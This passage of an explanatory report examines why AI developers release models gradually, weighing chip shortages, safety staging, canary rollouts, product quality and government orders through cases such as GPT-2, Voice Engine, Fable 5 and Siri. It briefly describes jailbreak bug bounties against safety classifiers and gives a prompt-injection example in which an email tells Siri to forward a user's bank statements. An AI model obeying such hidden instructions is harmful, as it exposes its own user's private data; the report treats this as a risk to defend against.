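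By 18 July Anthropic had dropped that plan for its more expensive subscriptions. Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, and holders of premium Team seats would keep Fable 5 permanently. Pro subscribers, who pay $20, and holders of standard Team seats would have to buy credits. They received a one-time credit of $100, enough for four of the $25 coding jobs described earlier.

The settlement was less generous than it sounded, even for those who kept the model. Max subscribers gained certainty, but their allowance fell by a third. An Anthropic bonus had raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* points out that it ended on the day the new arrangement began. For example, a subscriber with a normal weekly limit of 100 units would have had 150 with the bonus, of which 75 could go to Fable 5. From 20 July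 the limit would have been 100 again, with only 50 available for Fable 5.

### Did Anthropic find chips or change its mind?

Anthropic blamed unexpectedly high demand, and Android Authority reported that the company had widened access as more capacity came online. Some new chips probably arrived, since the SpaceX capacity was due to increase through June.

Willison thought a competitor had forced the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Fable 5 and, according to The Decoder, cost a third as much. On 12 July, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had just temporarily removed its five-hour usage limit for most paying subscribers, while Anthropic was again postponing its removal of Fable 5. Willison believed the uncertainty was driving users away from Anthropic. Six days later, after the settlement, Willison (2026) asked in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* why anyone would pay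 $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model. Willison accepted that concern about capacity had motivated the original plan, and wondered whether Anthropic would now have to train less to free enough chips.

Anthropic's own account gives this view some support. Unexpectedly high demand is a reason to end a free period early, but Anthropic extended this one twice and then made it permanent, so something else must have changed. Either Anthropic had more chips, or it had become more willing to use them for subscribers. New chips alone would not easily explain why it reduced everyone's weekly limits on the same day. It looks more like Anthropic was dividing a limited supply differently, protecting the customers it most feared losing and taking back some capacity from the rest.

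The case is circumstantial and rests mainly on timing. Nobody outside Anthropic has published figures for how it divided its chips that July, and the company may always have meant the bonus to be brief. Still, the most likely reading is that the shortage was real and that "when capacity allows" partly meant "when this becomes the best use of the capacity". GPT-5.6 Sol would have made it riskier for Anthropic to disappoint subscribers without increasing its supply of chips.

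Later price cuts make a compute shortage a weaker explanation for why some people still lack access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut costs for some users when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the company lowered the price to $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written with that model's release in November. A company that cannot meet demand at the old price has little reason to lower it unless the new model is cheaper to run. In that case, the shortage should be easing anyway.

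The launch offer for Fable 5.2 is more revealing. Anthropic's German help page *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote* lists a week of Fable use for Pro subscribers at no extra charge, starting on launch day, 9 November. Demand for a new model tends to be highest in its first week, so that would have been a bad time to invite Pro subscribers if chips were very scarce. The offer looks more like a free sample meant to sell credits or a more expensive plan.

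In early December, Pro subscribers still had to buy credits for all three Fable models, and Anthropic was advising those who wanted Fable 5 within a plan to upgrade to Max or Ultra. The temporary measure that began in June had become an ordinary difference between cheaper and more expensive plans. Capacity still matters, though. Forlini reports that Anthropic's October prospectus describes failure to secure enough of it as a significant risk, and that the company has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure.

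### The traces of a chip shortage

A shortage tends to affect a developer's other products too, because they run on the same chips. Two months before the Fable 5 launch, Axios reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages as demand outgrew its servers. A safety restriction on one new model would not cause those problems. Complaints about quality are harder to interpret. Thompson mentions users who accused Anthropic of making Claude less capable that spring, but a company can change a model's behaviour for many reasons, and users may be wrong that it changed.

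When access expands around the time a developer gains computing capacity, the timing suggests that a shortage had limited the rollout. GPT-4.5 reached Plus subscribers about when OpenAI expected its new chips, and Anthropic raised its limits on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. The dates need not match exactly, since developers can act on promised chips or quietly make a model cheaper to run.

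Developers who are rationing chips also care more about how much people use a model than about who those people are. Anthropic set a weekly limit for Max subscribers, which Fable models use up faster than other Claude models do. It did not ask subscribers what they wanted Fable 5 for. For the same reason, a company short of chips will usually restrict video more tightly than text.

A company may also use price tiers and quotas simply to earn more, but that motive is easier to tell from a shortage once supply improves. A developer that was only short of chips should then raise its limits or open the feature to cheaper plans, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 within a week. If a developer cuts prices and offers free trials but still keeps the feature off its cheaper plans, as Anthropic did in November, it is probably protecting sales of its more expensive plans.

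## Releases staged for safety

A developer with idle chips may still hold a model back because it does not yet know what harm people could do with the model. A shortage of computing capacity can also contribute, but in several well-documented cases it could explain little or none of the delay.

### The release loop

A staged release repeats a cycle in which the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, chooses who may use it, watches what they do, improves the safeguards, and then widens access or stops. Each step should let the developer answer a question it could not answer before.

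| Step | What it should teach the developer | What should trigger the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network | An estimate of the danger that is good enough to act on |
| Choose who may use it | Which people and uses carry an acceptable risk | Terms that those users accept, and a way to cut them off |
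| Watch use | What people attempt, and what the safeguards miss | Enough use to reveal where the safeguards fail |
| Improve the safeguards | Whether they survive attacks by skilled testers | A result that meets a standard the developer set beforehand |
| Widen access or stop | Whether the earlier findings hold for more people | New users or a stronger model, which start the loop again |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrates the first step. In one trial, ten chemists with PhDs worked separately on a scenario involving a novel chemical weapon, seven with the model's help and three with only the internet. Anthropic used a version without the usual trained refusals, which could have hidden what the model was able to do. Outside experts graded the plans, and Anthropic concluded that the model had helped significantly. With only three people in the comparison group,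 a trial like this can reveal a large effect but can't measure a modest one, so the developer still has to judge the danger.

The third step has a built-in weakness because a developer picks first users it trusts, and they seldom try to do harm. It can learn little about how criminals would use the same model from months of clean records at banks and security firms, and a small group of users may also miss rare failures. Developers therefore pay or invite outsiders to attack the safeguards, separately from the customer preview.

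The loop also depends on developers being able to withdraw access. They can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so for downloadable models they have to rely mostly on tests before release.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that could write passable news stories. In February it published a version with 124 million weights, 8% of the full size, and withheld the full model because people might use it to produce fake news. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the company began to speak of a "staged release" only in May, when it revised its position. The stages were therefore partly an afterthought. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

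Anyone who wanted GPT-2 had to run it on their own machine. OpenAI needed no more chips to release a large version than a small one, so a shortage of inference capacity could not have caused the nine-month wait for the largest version.

Smaller models write less convincing text, so OpenAI could see what people did with a weak version before it released a stronger one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, four research groups studied the full model before its public release. Cornell University examined whether readers believed its output, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tried to detect the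 model's text after further training had changed its style.

OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one Cornell group had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In the same post that announced the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

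The Cornell team later compared the sizes. On a credibility scale of 0 to 10, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI concluded that releasing the full model would add little danger and became more inclined to do so. This is the clearest example of a staged release serving its safety purpose, because the company could make the comparison only after it had built and tested several sizes.

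But Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got usable propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, while the company thought a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million, and one that wrongly flagged 0.1% would still flag 1,000.

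In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to publish the full model. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse" and admitted that it could not know of every threat. But it had never said how bad a finding would have to be to change the plan, and the propaganda result did not stop the release. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the process could have ended differently.

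From the start, critics thought the caution was excessive, and some called it a publicity stunt. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open version after a master's degree at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models were the best tools for detecting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging the release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but set a valuable precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of its own text generator, Grover, praised the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

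Huyen's view has held up best. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its original plan in order to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Arguably, the plan itself held back the last stage. Safety was still the reason for the plan, but finishing the research a month earlier might not have brought the full model out any sooner.

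### The open-weight delay of 2025

OpenAI faced the same irreversible step again in July 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of a new language model. A week before the launch, Altman announced an indefinite delay. He wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because once weights are out "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research head at OpenAI, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire it the way it can retire a hosted model.

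Other people would run this model on their own chips too, so a shortage of inference capacity is an implausible cause of the delay. But that does not prove that safety set the date. Altman had already postponed the same model in June, and Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) gives the reason as "something unexpected and quite amazing". That sounds like a research result worth including, so the June delay may have been about product readiness. From outside, both delays looked like a missed date. OpenAI may have used the extra weeks in July to improve the model as well as to test it.

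The safety reason is still believable. Altman gave up a publicly announced date without setting a new one, and extra tests are most useful just before an irreversible step. OpenAI released the weights on 5 August as gpt-oss.

### Voice Engine

A compute shortage is harder to rule out for hosted models because they run on the developer's chips. It becomes easier to rule out when the public already uses the same model for something else.

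Voice Engine, a speech model that OpenAI developed in late 2022, needs only a 15-second recording of a person to read text aloud in their voice. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company released it one use at a time. From September 2023 the model supplied the voices in ChatGPT's Voice Mode. From November 2023 developers could use it through the API to read text aloud in six preset voices, made from recordings by professional actors. In March 2024 OpenAI let a small group of partners create custom voices. Three months later it was still withholding that feature from everyone else and had not decided whether to release it widely.

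OpenAI does not retrain the model for a new speaker, so a sentence in a customer's own voice should take about as much computing as the same sentence in a preset voice. Custom voices would have attracted some extra use, but the company was already selling speech to developers. A chip shortage is therefore a poor explanation for why OpenAI accepted recordings from actors but not from customers.

The risk of impersonation explains the difference much better. OpenAI's partners had to get the original speaker's explicit approval and tell listeners that the voice came from AI. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. One purpose of the preview was to persuade banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, so OpenAI was partly waiting for others to adapt. Fear of lawsuits over stolen voices could have led to the same restriction, and that motive is hard to separate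 from safety because both come from the same possible misuse.

OpenAI's API *Changelog* (2026) lists custom voices for "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, 21 months after the partner preview. The entry does not mention Voice Engine, and the feature may use a newer model. Even so, OpenAI was still choosing who could copy a voice long after anyone with an API account could use text-to-speech.

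### One model in two forms

Anthropic used a different method in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted forms of one model. Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development. They also screen for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a rival model.

In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and the user receives a notice. By default, the API blocks the request and returns the category of the refusal, although a programmer can choose to send it to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Most people writing reports or ordinary software would rarely trigger one, while at launch Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including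 harmless ones.

Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. They found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one, and Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch, so it began keeping all traffic to the two models for 30 days, including from business customers, to help staff spot attacks spread over many requests.

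Vetted users get only the exemptions their work requires. Security partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, received the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned the reverse for approved biologists, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones.

A chip shortage cannot plausibly explain this arrangement. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same price and ran the same weights, so a company that could not get Mythos 5 could run just as many tokens on Fable 5 and use as many chips. The fallback to Opus 4.8, which costs half as much, does save some computing. But even if 5% of all use went to it, the saving would be only 2.5%, assuming price is a fair guide to computing. A developer trying to stretch its capacity has far more effective methods, such as the limits Anthropic placed on subscribers the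 same day.

The launch date is weaker evidence. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said wider access would depend on better safeguards, and in June it said it had built them. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 then because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". A condition a company states in advance deserves more weight than a reason it gives afterwards. But Anthropic published no measurable standard in April, so outsiders cannot check whether it met or relaxed its standard. It had also gained a large supply of chips in May, which could also explain the timing.

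Anthropic said it chose to launch sooner with classifiers that blocked too much, rather than spend longer teaching them to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones. It promised to narrow them later. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Penn describes the approach as "deliberately more conservative". A developer therefore has some choice over when it meets its safety requirement, because it can often launch earlier by accepting a worse product for some customers.

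Some of the safeguards also serve Anthropic's business. Blocking distillation makes it harder for competitors to copy the model. Anthropic says the classifier for frontier AI development is needed to avoid speeding up other developers who may have weaker safeguards, but any company would like its rivals to go slower. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as giving degraded answers to prompts about building advanced AI. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic had changed this classifier's response so that such requests went to an Opus model, as other flagged requests did.

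Progress for vetted users was slower. Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a broader Mythos 5 programme, and Anthropic was expanding access in consultation with the US government, so it did not fully control the pace. When Anthropic released version 5.1 in September, it kept the two forms. It also put Mythos 5.1's abilities into Claude Security, a product for all of its Enterprise customers, who could then benefit from the restricted model without direct access to it.

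### Waiting for the API

OpenAI has several times given a new model to ChatGPT subscribers before API customers, and has cited safety. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 5 February that the company was "working to safely enable API access soon". GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, meaning it might enable real harm.

Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, explains the concern that full API access would let people automate the model at scale. An API customer is also often another company whose own users OpenAI does not know, whereas in the ChatGPT app OpenAI deals with the account holder directly. API customers can attach an identifier to each user's requests, and since June 2026 a dashboard has listed blocked requests by identifier.

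Subscribers also had limited access. OpenAI sent some suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, and *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot for defenders who wanted fuller use of the model. By August 2026 the company had two levels of access for approved defenders. One offered general models for work such as reviewing code, and the other required separate approval for models trained to test attacks.

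The changelog dates the API releases, and SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the launch date of GPT-5.2-Codex.

| Model | First available to ChatGPT subscribers | Available on the API | Gap | OpenAI's cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 27 days | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 24 February 2026 | 19 days | High |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 1 day | High |

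These gaps shrank as the models became better at hacking, whereas they should have grown if danger alone had set them. OpenAI may have moved faster because it could reuse earlier work, since it had introduced cybersecurity safeguards with GPT-5.2 and refined them for each later model. A growing supply of chips, or a greater hurry to release, would also produce the same three dates.

The longest wait, for GPT-5.2-Codex, is also the hardest to attribute to danger. OpenAI wrote that the model did not reach the High level and that it had planned the release "with future capability growth in mind", so it may have been practicing for later models. But Willison points out in *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* that some previous Codex models had also reached the API late. OpenAI builds these models for its own coding tools, so part of the delay was probably routine. It also gains subscribers when its tools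 have a model that competitors' tools lack.

A chip shortage is possible but doesn't fit the order of release well. OpenAI gave subscribers all three of these models first, whereas subscribers had to wait for GPT-4.5. It might have done so even during a shortage if it valued its own products more than its API customers, as Microsoft prioritized its own products over Azure customers. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the High rating, the diverted requests and the pilot for defenders all fit the safety explanation, and safeguards more likely than not accounted for at least part of the 19 days.

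OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) said on 23 April that API deployments "require different safeguards" and that the company was working with partners and customers on the requirements for serving the model at scale. The API opened the next day. OpenAI can hardly have designed and tested new safeguards overnight, so it must have finished most of the work before the first launch. The one-day delay may have been for a final test or a partner's approval, or the company may have planned a two-day launch all along.

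The stated safety reason could be true even though the API release came only one day later, because the safeguards could have taken months of work. The short gap doesn't rule out a chip shortage either, since OpenAI may have wanted to see a day of demand before adding API traffic, and "at scale" could cover that concern as well. The best evidence for the safety reason is that OpenAI updated the system card on 24 April to describe the additional safeguards for the API. The update makes it likely that the safeguards were real, but not that they were what held up the release. If they were, finishing them earlier would have given API customers access one day sooner.

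### What the safety frameworks require

The frameworks behind these decisions set conditions for release but no timetable. Goldman reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company will not release a model rated High until it has put safeguards in place. The framework mentions trusted access as one possible safeguard.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, specialists test several versions of a model against thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the results mean. Anthropic may release a model that crosses a threshold if it judges that the safeguards keep the risk low. The company treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and its protections include controlling who is exempt from the classifiers.

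The judgment was harder for novel weapons, where Anthropic's threshold is a model that could replace the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. The company decided that Mythos 5 fell short, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, and restricted advanced biology anyway. OpenAI likewise delayed the API release of GPT-5.2-Codex, although the model did not have a High rating. Developers stage access to models below their formal thresholds as well as above them, so the absence of a high rating does not rule out a safety motive.

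The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes staged access among its examples of safety measures, such as limiting an API to vetted users, widening access based on monitoring, and withholding downloadable weights at first. Signatories may choose other measures that suit the risk. A company could therefore satisfy the Code or its own safety framework by launching to everyone on the first day with strong enough safeguards, so a slow rollout doesn't by itself show that either one required it.

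### The traces of a safety restriction

A safety restriction usually depends on who the users are or what they ask for, and very little on how much computing they use. Fable 5's classifiers, unlike its weekly limits, could block a short question about breaking into a server but allow a day-long coding job that used thousands of times as much computing.

The restricted feature often runs on a model that the public already uses, as with Voice Engine and Mythos 5. This is the best evidence against a chip shortage, since the developer has shown that it can serve the model. It is weaker evidence against other explanations, because a legal worry or an unfinished feature could also keep custom voices from the public.

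Staging a release for safety should also produce documents, such as test results, thresholds and descriptions of new safeguards. Developers now publish a system card with most major models, so a card alone is weak evidence. A card that changes when access widens, as GPT-5.5's did, is better evidence. A numerical condition published before the test is stronger still, because others can check whether it was met, but none of the cases here had one.

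The rarest evidence that a release was staged for safety is a halt caused by a finding. Partners' research on GPT-2 never halted its release, and Anthropic and OpenAI later widened access to most of the models they had staged. The closest case is the open-weight delay of July 2025, when Altman withdrew the launch date days before the planned launch. But he cited only "high-risk areas" and did not say whether OpenAI had found anything in them.

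## Rollouts paced by product quality and routine engineering

A developer with plenty of chips and no fear of misuse would probably still release a new feature gradually, because large online services release almost everything that way. According to *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter from Google's handbook for engineers, very few launches are "push-button", meaning that the whole world gets a new product at once. Almost all updates to Google's services go out gradually, with checks between the steps. Google counts any new code that visibly changes an application as a launch, and sometimes has 70 launches in a week.

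A gradual rollout is therefore weak evidence of either a shortage or a danger. To use invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is short of chips. Suppose too that every developer short of chips widens access in steps, and that 95% of the others do the same. Seeing a gradual rollout should then raise the observer's estimate only to 21%.

Words like "staged" and "safe" do little to show why a company is releasing a product gradually. In advice to Android developers, Google (2018) described "staged releases" as part of the normal process for an app with 100,000 users and a new version every Monday. Google's launch engineers also approve launches they consider "safe", which mainly means that the servers will stay up. An AI company that promises a safe, staged rollout may therefore be trying to prevent misuse, or only crashes.

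### How a canary release works

Engineers call the first small step of a rollout a canary release, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. To control who gets the change, they often use a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for some accounts and off for others. A typical release goes like this:

1. Engineers install the new code with the feature switched off, so nobody notices it.
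2. They switch it on for a small share of users. One way is to convert each account's identifier into a number from 0 to 99 and pick the accounts below a cutoff.
3. They compare those users with a control group that still has the old version, looking at how often requests fail and how long answers take.
4. If the two groups look alike, they raise the cutoff. If the new version does worse, they switch it off.

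Two people with the same phone, subscription and home town can therefore get a feature a week apart because of an arbitrary number. To outsiders, this can look like rationing or vetting.

Google's *Canarying Releases* uses an example to show why the control group matters. Engineers send 5% of traffic to a new version that fails on 20% of requests. The failure rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which could be ordinary noise, but the fault is obvious when engineers measure the new and old versions separately. Comparing the service before and after a change works less well because usage differs between days, such as Sunday and Monday.

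Google Cloud says the navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, though that figure comes from a page promoting a tool for making such releases.

It works less well for AI features. When a chatbot gives a false answer in good English, the server still records a successful request. To find such errors, a developer needs people or other models to judge the answers, which takes longer than counting crashes.

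Canary releases also overlap with capacity planning. Some Google products drew up to 15 times the expected traffic at launch, so the company often launches in one country first or limits sign-ups per day. A smooth start does not prove that the servers can handle all users, since many performance problems appear only under heavy load.

### What a clean trial can rule out

A small trial finds common faults and misses rare ones. Suppose a feature fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set that chance to 5%:

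(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30.

If a feature works a thousand times in a row in testing, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. It could still fail for 9,000 people if 3 million each use it once. Ruling out a fault that occurs once in a million uses would take about 3 million uses without a failure, which no internal test team is likely to manage by hand.

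Developers get those numbers by letting in more people at each step. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes an optional seven-day schedule. The table applies the 3/n rule to that schedule for an imaginary app with 3 million users, assuming that each person uses the new version once and that no failures have been seen so far.

| Day | Share of users | People with the update | Failure rate not yet ruled out | Failures that rate would cause among everyone else |
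|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 297 |
| 2 | 2% | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 147 |
| 3 | 5% | 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 57 |
| 4 | 10% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 27 |
| 5 | 20% | 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 12 |
| 6 | 50% | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 3 |
| 7 | 100% | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |

If the developer has reached a share f of its users without a failure, the number still at risk is about 3(1 − f)/f, whatever the total. The last column would therefore be the same for an app with 300 million users, which is a good reason to plan a rollout in percentages.

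Apple picks a random sample of people who have automatic updates switched on, but anyone else can download the new version by hand, so the schedule could not keep a dangerous feature away from someone who wanted it. An app maker can pause for a total of up to 30 days, so even a troubled release takes at most 37 days unless its maker withdraws it. Such routine caution can explain a wait of days or a few weeks, but it is a poor explanation for a wait of six months.

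The same arithmetic applies to safety testing, which is one reason people confuse it with routine product testing. Eypasch and colleagues had in mind surgeons who reported no complications, though a run of successful operations could not rule out a future disaster. An AI developer's safety staff and its product engineers can both truthfully say that they want to see results from a small group before they admit more people.

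But the rule assumes that future uses will resemble the trial. That is roughly true for crashes but quite wrong for attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the system fail and then repeats it.

### Siri, two years late

A developer can find a frequent fault without a public trial. If a feature fails one time in five, the chance of 14 uses in a row without a failure is under 5%, so the developer's own staff will soon notice. Poor quality is therefore more likely to delay a launch than to slow the widening of access afterwards.

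Apple's voice assistant Siri is a well-documented example. In June 2024 the company promised a version that would draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks across apps. On 7 March 2025 a spokeswoman said delivering it would take "longer than we thought". TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025) reproduced her statement. The writer John Gruber, who had received the statement, was not surprised. His Daring Fireball article *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) noted that the features were missing from the test versions of Apple's next update, which developers already had.

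A week later, Bloomberg reported on an internal meeting about the delay. *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quotes Bloomberg's account, in which Robby Walker, a senior manager on Siri, blamed quality and told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Someone who made five requests would have a 33% chance of seeing all five succeed at the 80% rate and a 13% chance at the two-thirds rate.

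Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, gave the technical reason that June in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025). Apple had designed two architectures for the new Siri and had the first one working before it made the promise. It expected to ship by December 2024, or by spring at the latest. After months of improvements, the first design still wasn't good enough, and Apple switched to the second. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, gave much the same account a year later, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

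All of these explanations come from Apple, whose executives would rather talk about high standards than a failed design. Walker's figures are the best evidence because they were embarrassing and he gave them to staff. Apple's delay also fits a quality problem better than a chip shortage. A company short of chips can serve a few customers and make the rest wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, but Apple didn't give the new Siri to any customers.

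The finished product, Siri AI, was also rolled out gradually. Apple (2026) announced it on 8 June as a beta for later in the year, in English first. The software came out on 14 September, and MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) reported that users still had to join a waitlist. On 6 November, 53 days after the launch, Chawake (2026) reported in *iPhone users no longer have to wait in line for Siri AI* that Apple had dropped the waitlist.

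Apple's June announcement did not mention a waitlist or give a reason for one. PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops* (2026) relayed a report, without naming its source, that Apple had used the beta waitlist to work out how many servers it needed. That is plausible, because Siri AI sends some requests to Apple's servers, and MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026) reported that demanding features such as image generation have daily limits, which a paid storage plan raises. But the beta may also have had faults that Apple wanted to fix before giving everyone access. Quality problems caused most of the two-year delay, though a shortage of servers may well have caused part of the 53 days.

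### GPT-5 and three reasons at once

The reasons OpenAI gave for delaying GPT-5 are harder to separate. In February 2025 Altman said that GPT-5 would combine several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3, which OpenAI would no longer release separately. On 4 April he wrote on X that OpenAI would instead release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, within weeks, and GPT-5 in a few months.

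Altman gave three reasons. OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, combining everything smoothly was harder than expected, and the company wanted enough capacity for what it expected to be unprecedented demand. The first two concern product readiness, and the third concerns chips. Altman called the chance to improve the model the most exciting reason, but it may not have determined the date.

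Integrating GPT-5's parts was evidently a real difficulty. OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini separately on 16 April, so it already had one of GPT-5's main ingredients working and enough chips to offer it to paying customers, but it had not yet put it together with the rest. When GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, the part that chose which model should answer each question failed for some of the first day, and Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

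Capacity could still have set the release date, because OpenAI also gave GPT-5 to free users, a far larger group than the subscribers who got o3. Without knowing when the combined system first worked well enough, an outsider can't tell whether chips or engineering determined the date.

### Unsafe or unfinished?

When Apple announced the Siri delay, Willison suggested in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that the reason might instead be security. The new Siri would read private data, act on the user's behalf and take in text from strangers, such as emails. That combination would expose it to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message and the model follows them. For example, an attacker could send an email with instructions for Siri to forward the user's bank statements.

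It can be hard to tell whether an assistant with that weakness is unsafe or just unfinished. Some cases are clear, such as a voice mode that answers too slowly (unfinished) or a model that helps a stranger make a weapon (unsafe). Wrong actions are harder to classify, and agents that operate a computer take many of them.

Asking who bears the harm does not always separate safety problems from product quality problems. Under this test, a failure is a safety problem if it hurts anyone other than the person who chose to use the feature, and otherwise a quality problem. The test correctly classifies a badly written summary as a quality problem and a cloned voice that deceives a bank as a safety problem. But it wrongly treats prompt injection, where the victim is usually the user, as a quality problem, along with medical advice that kills the person who asked for it. It also wrongly counts an assistant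 sending a friend the same invitation twice as a safety problem.

A better test is to imagine that the feature fails just as often but every failure is harmless and easy to undo. If the developer would still hold it back, the reason is quality. At the success rates Walker described, Apple would probably still have delayed Siri, because he wanted users to have something reliable. The delay therefore counts as product readiness, even if Willison was right that Siri also had a security problem. By contrast, a developer would release an assistant that handles 99% of requests well but occasionally obeys a stranger's email if its failures were harmless, so the reason for holding that assistant back is safety.

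Developers sometimes run a version of this test by making the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends, buys or deletes anything. If this safeguard is enough for them to launch, they were worried about harm.

The test fails when the harm an error could cause determines how good the product has to be. People will tolerate a mistake in one draft email out of twenty, but not in one payment out of twenty. For an agent that makes payments, the same errors make it unreliable and dangerous, so fixing them addresses both problems. If a company attributes such a delay to "quality and safety", both words refer to the same requirement.

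## Rollouts held back by governments and law

A developer can rent more chips, finish its safety tests or repair a faulty feature, but it can't control what a government decides. Officials may order a company to withdraw a model, ask it to wait, or insist on approving its customers. If a law leaves a company unsure of its duties, the company may also launch everywhere else first.

Officials often share the worry that leads developers to stage releases. In June 2026 the US government, Anthropic and OpenAI were all concerned that new models would help hackers, but they disagreed about when the safeguards were good enough. A company that applies its own standard can launch as soon as it is satisfied, but if officials must be satisfied too, it has to wait for their tests, answer their questions, and may have to meet a standard it thinks is wrong.

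### An order three days after launch

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. Because the partner preview would come next, the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days. By its own terms, this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

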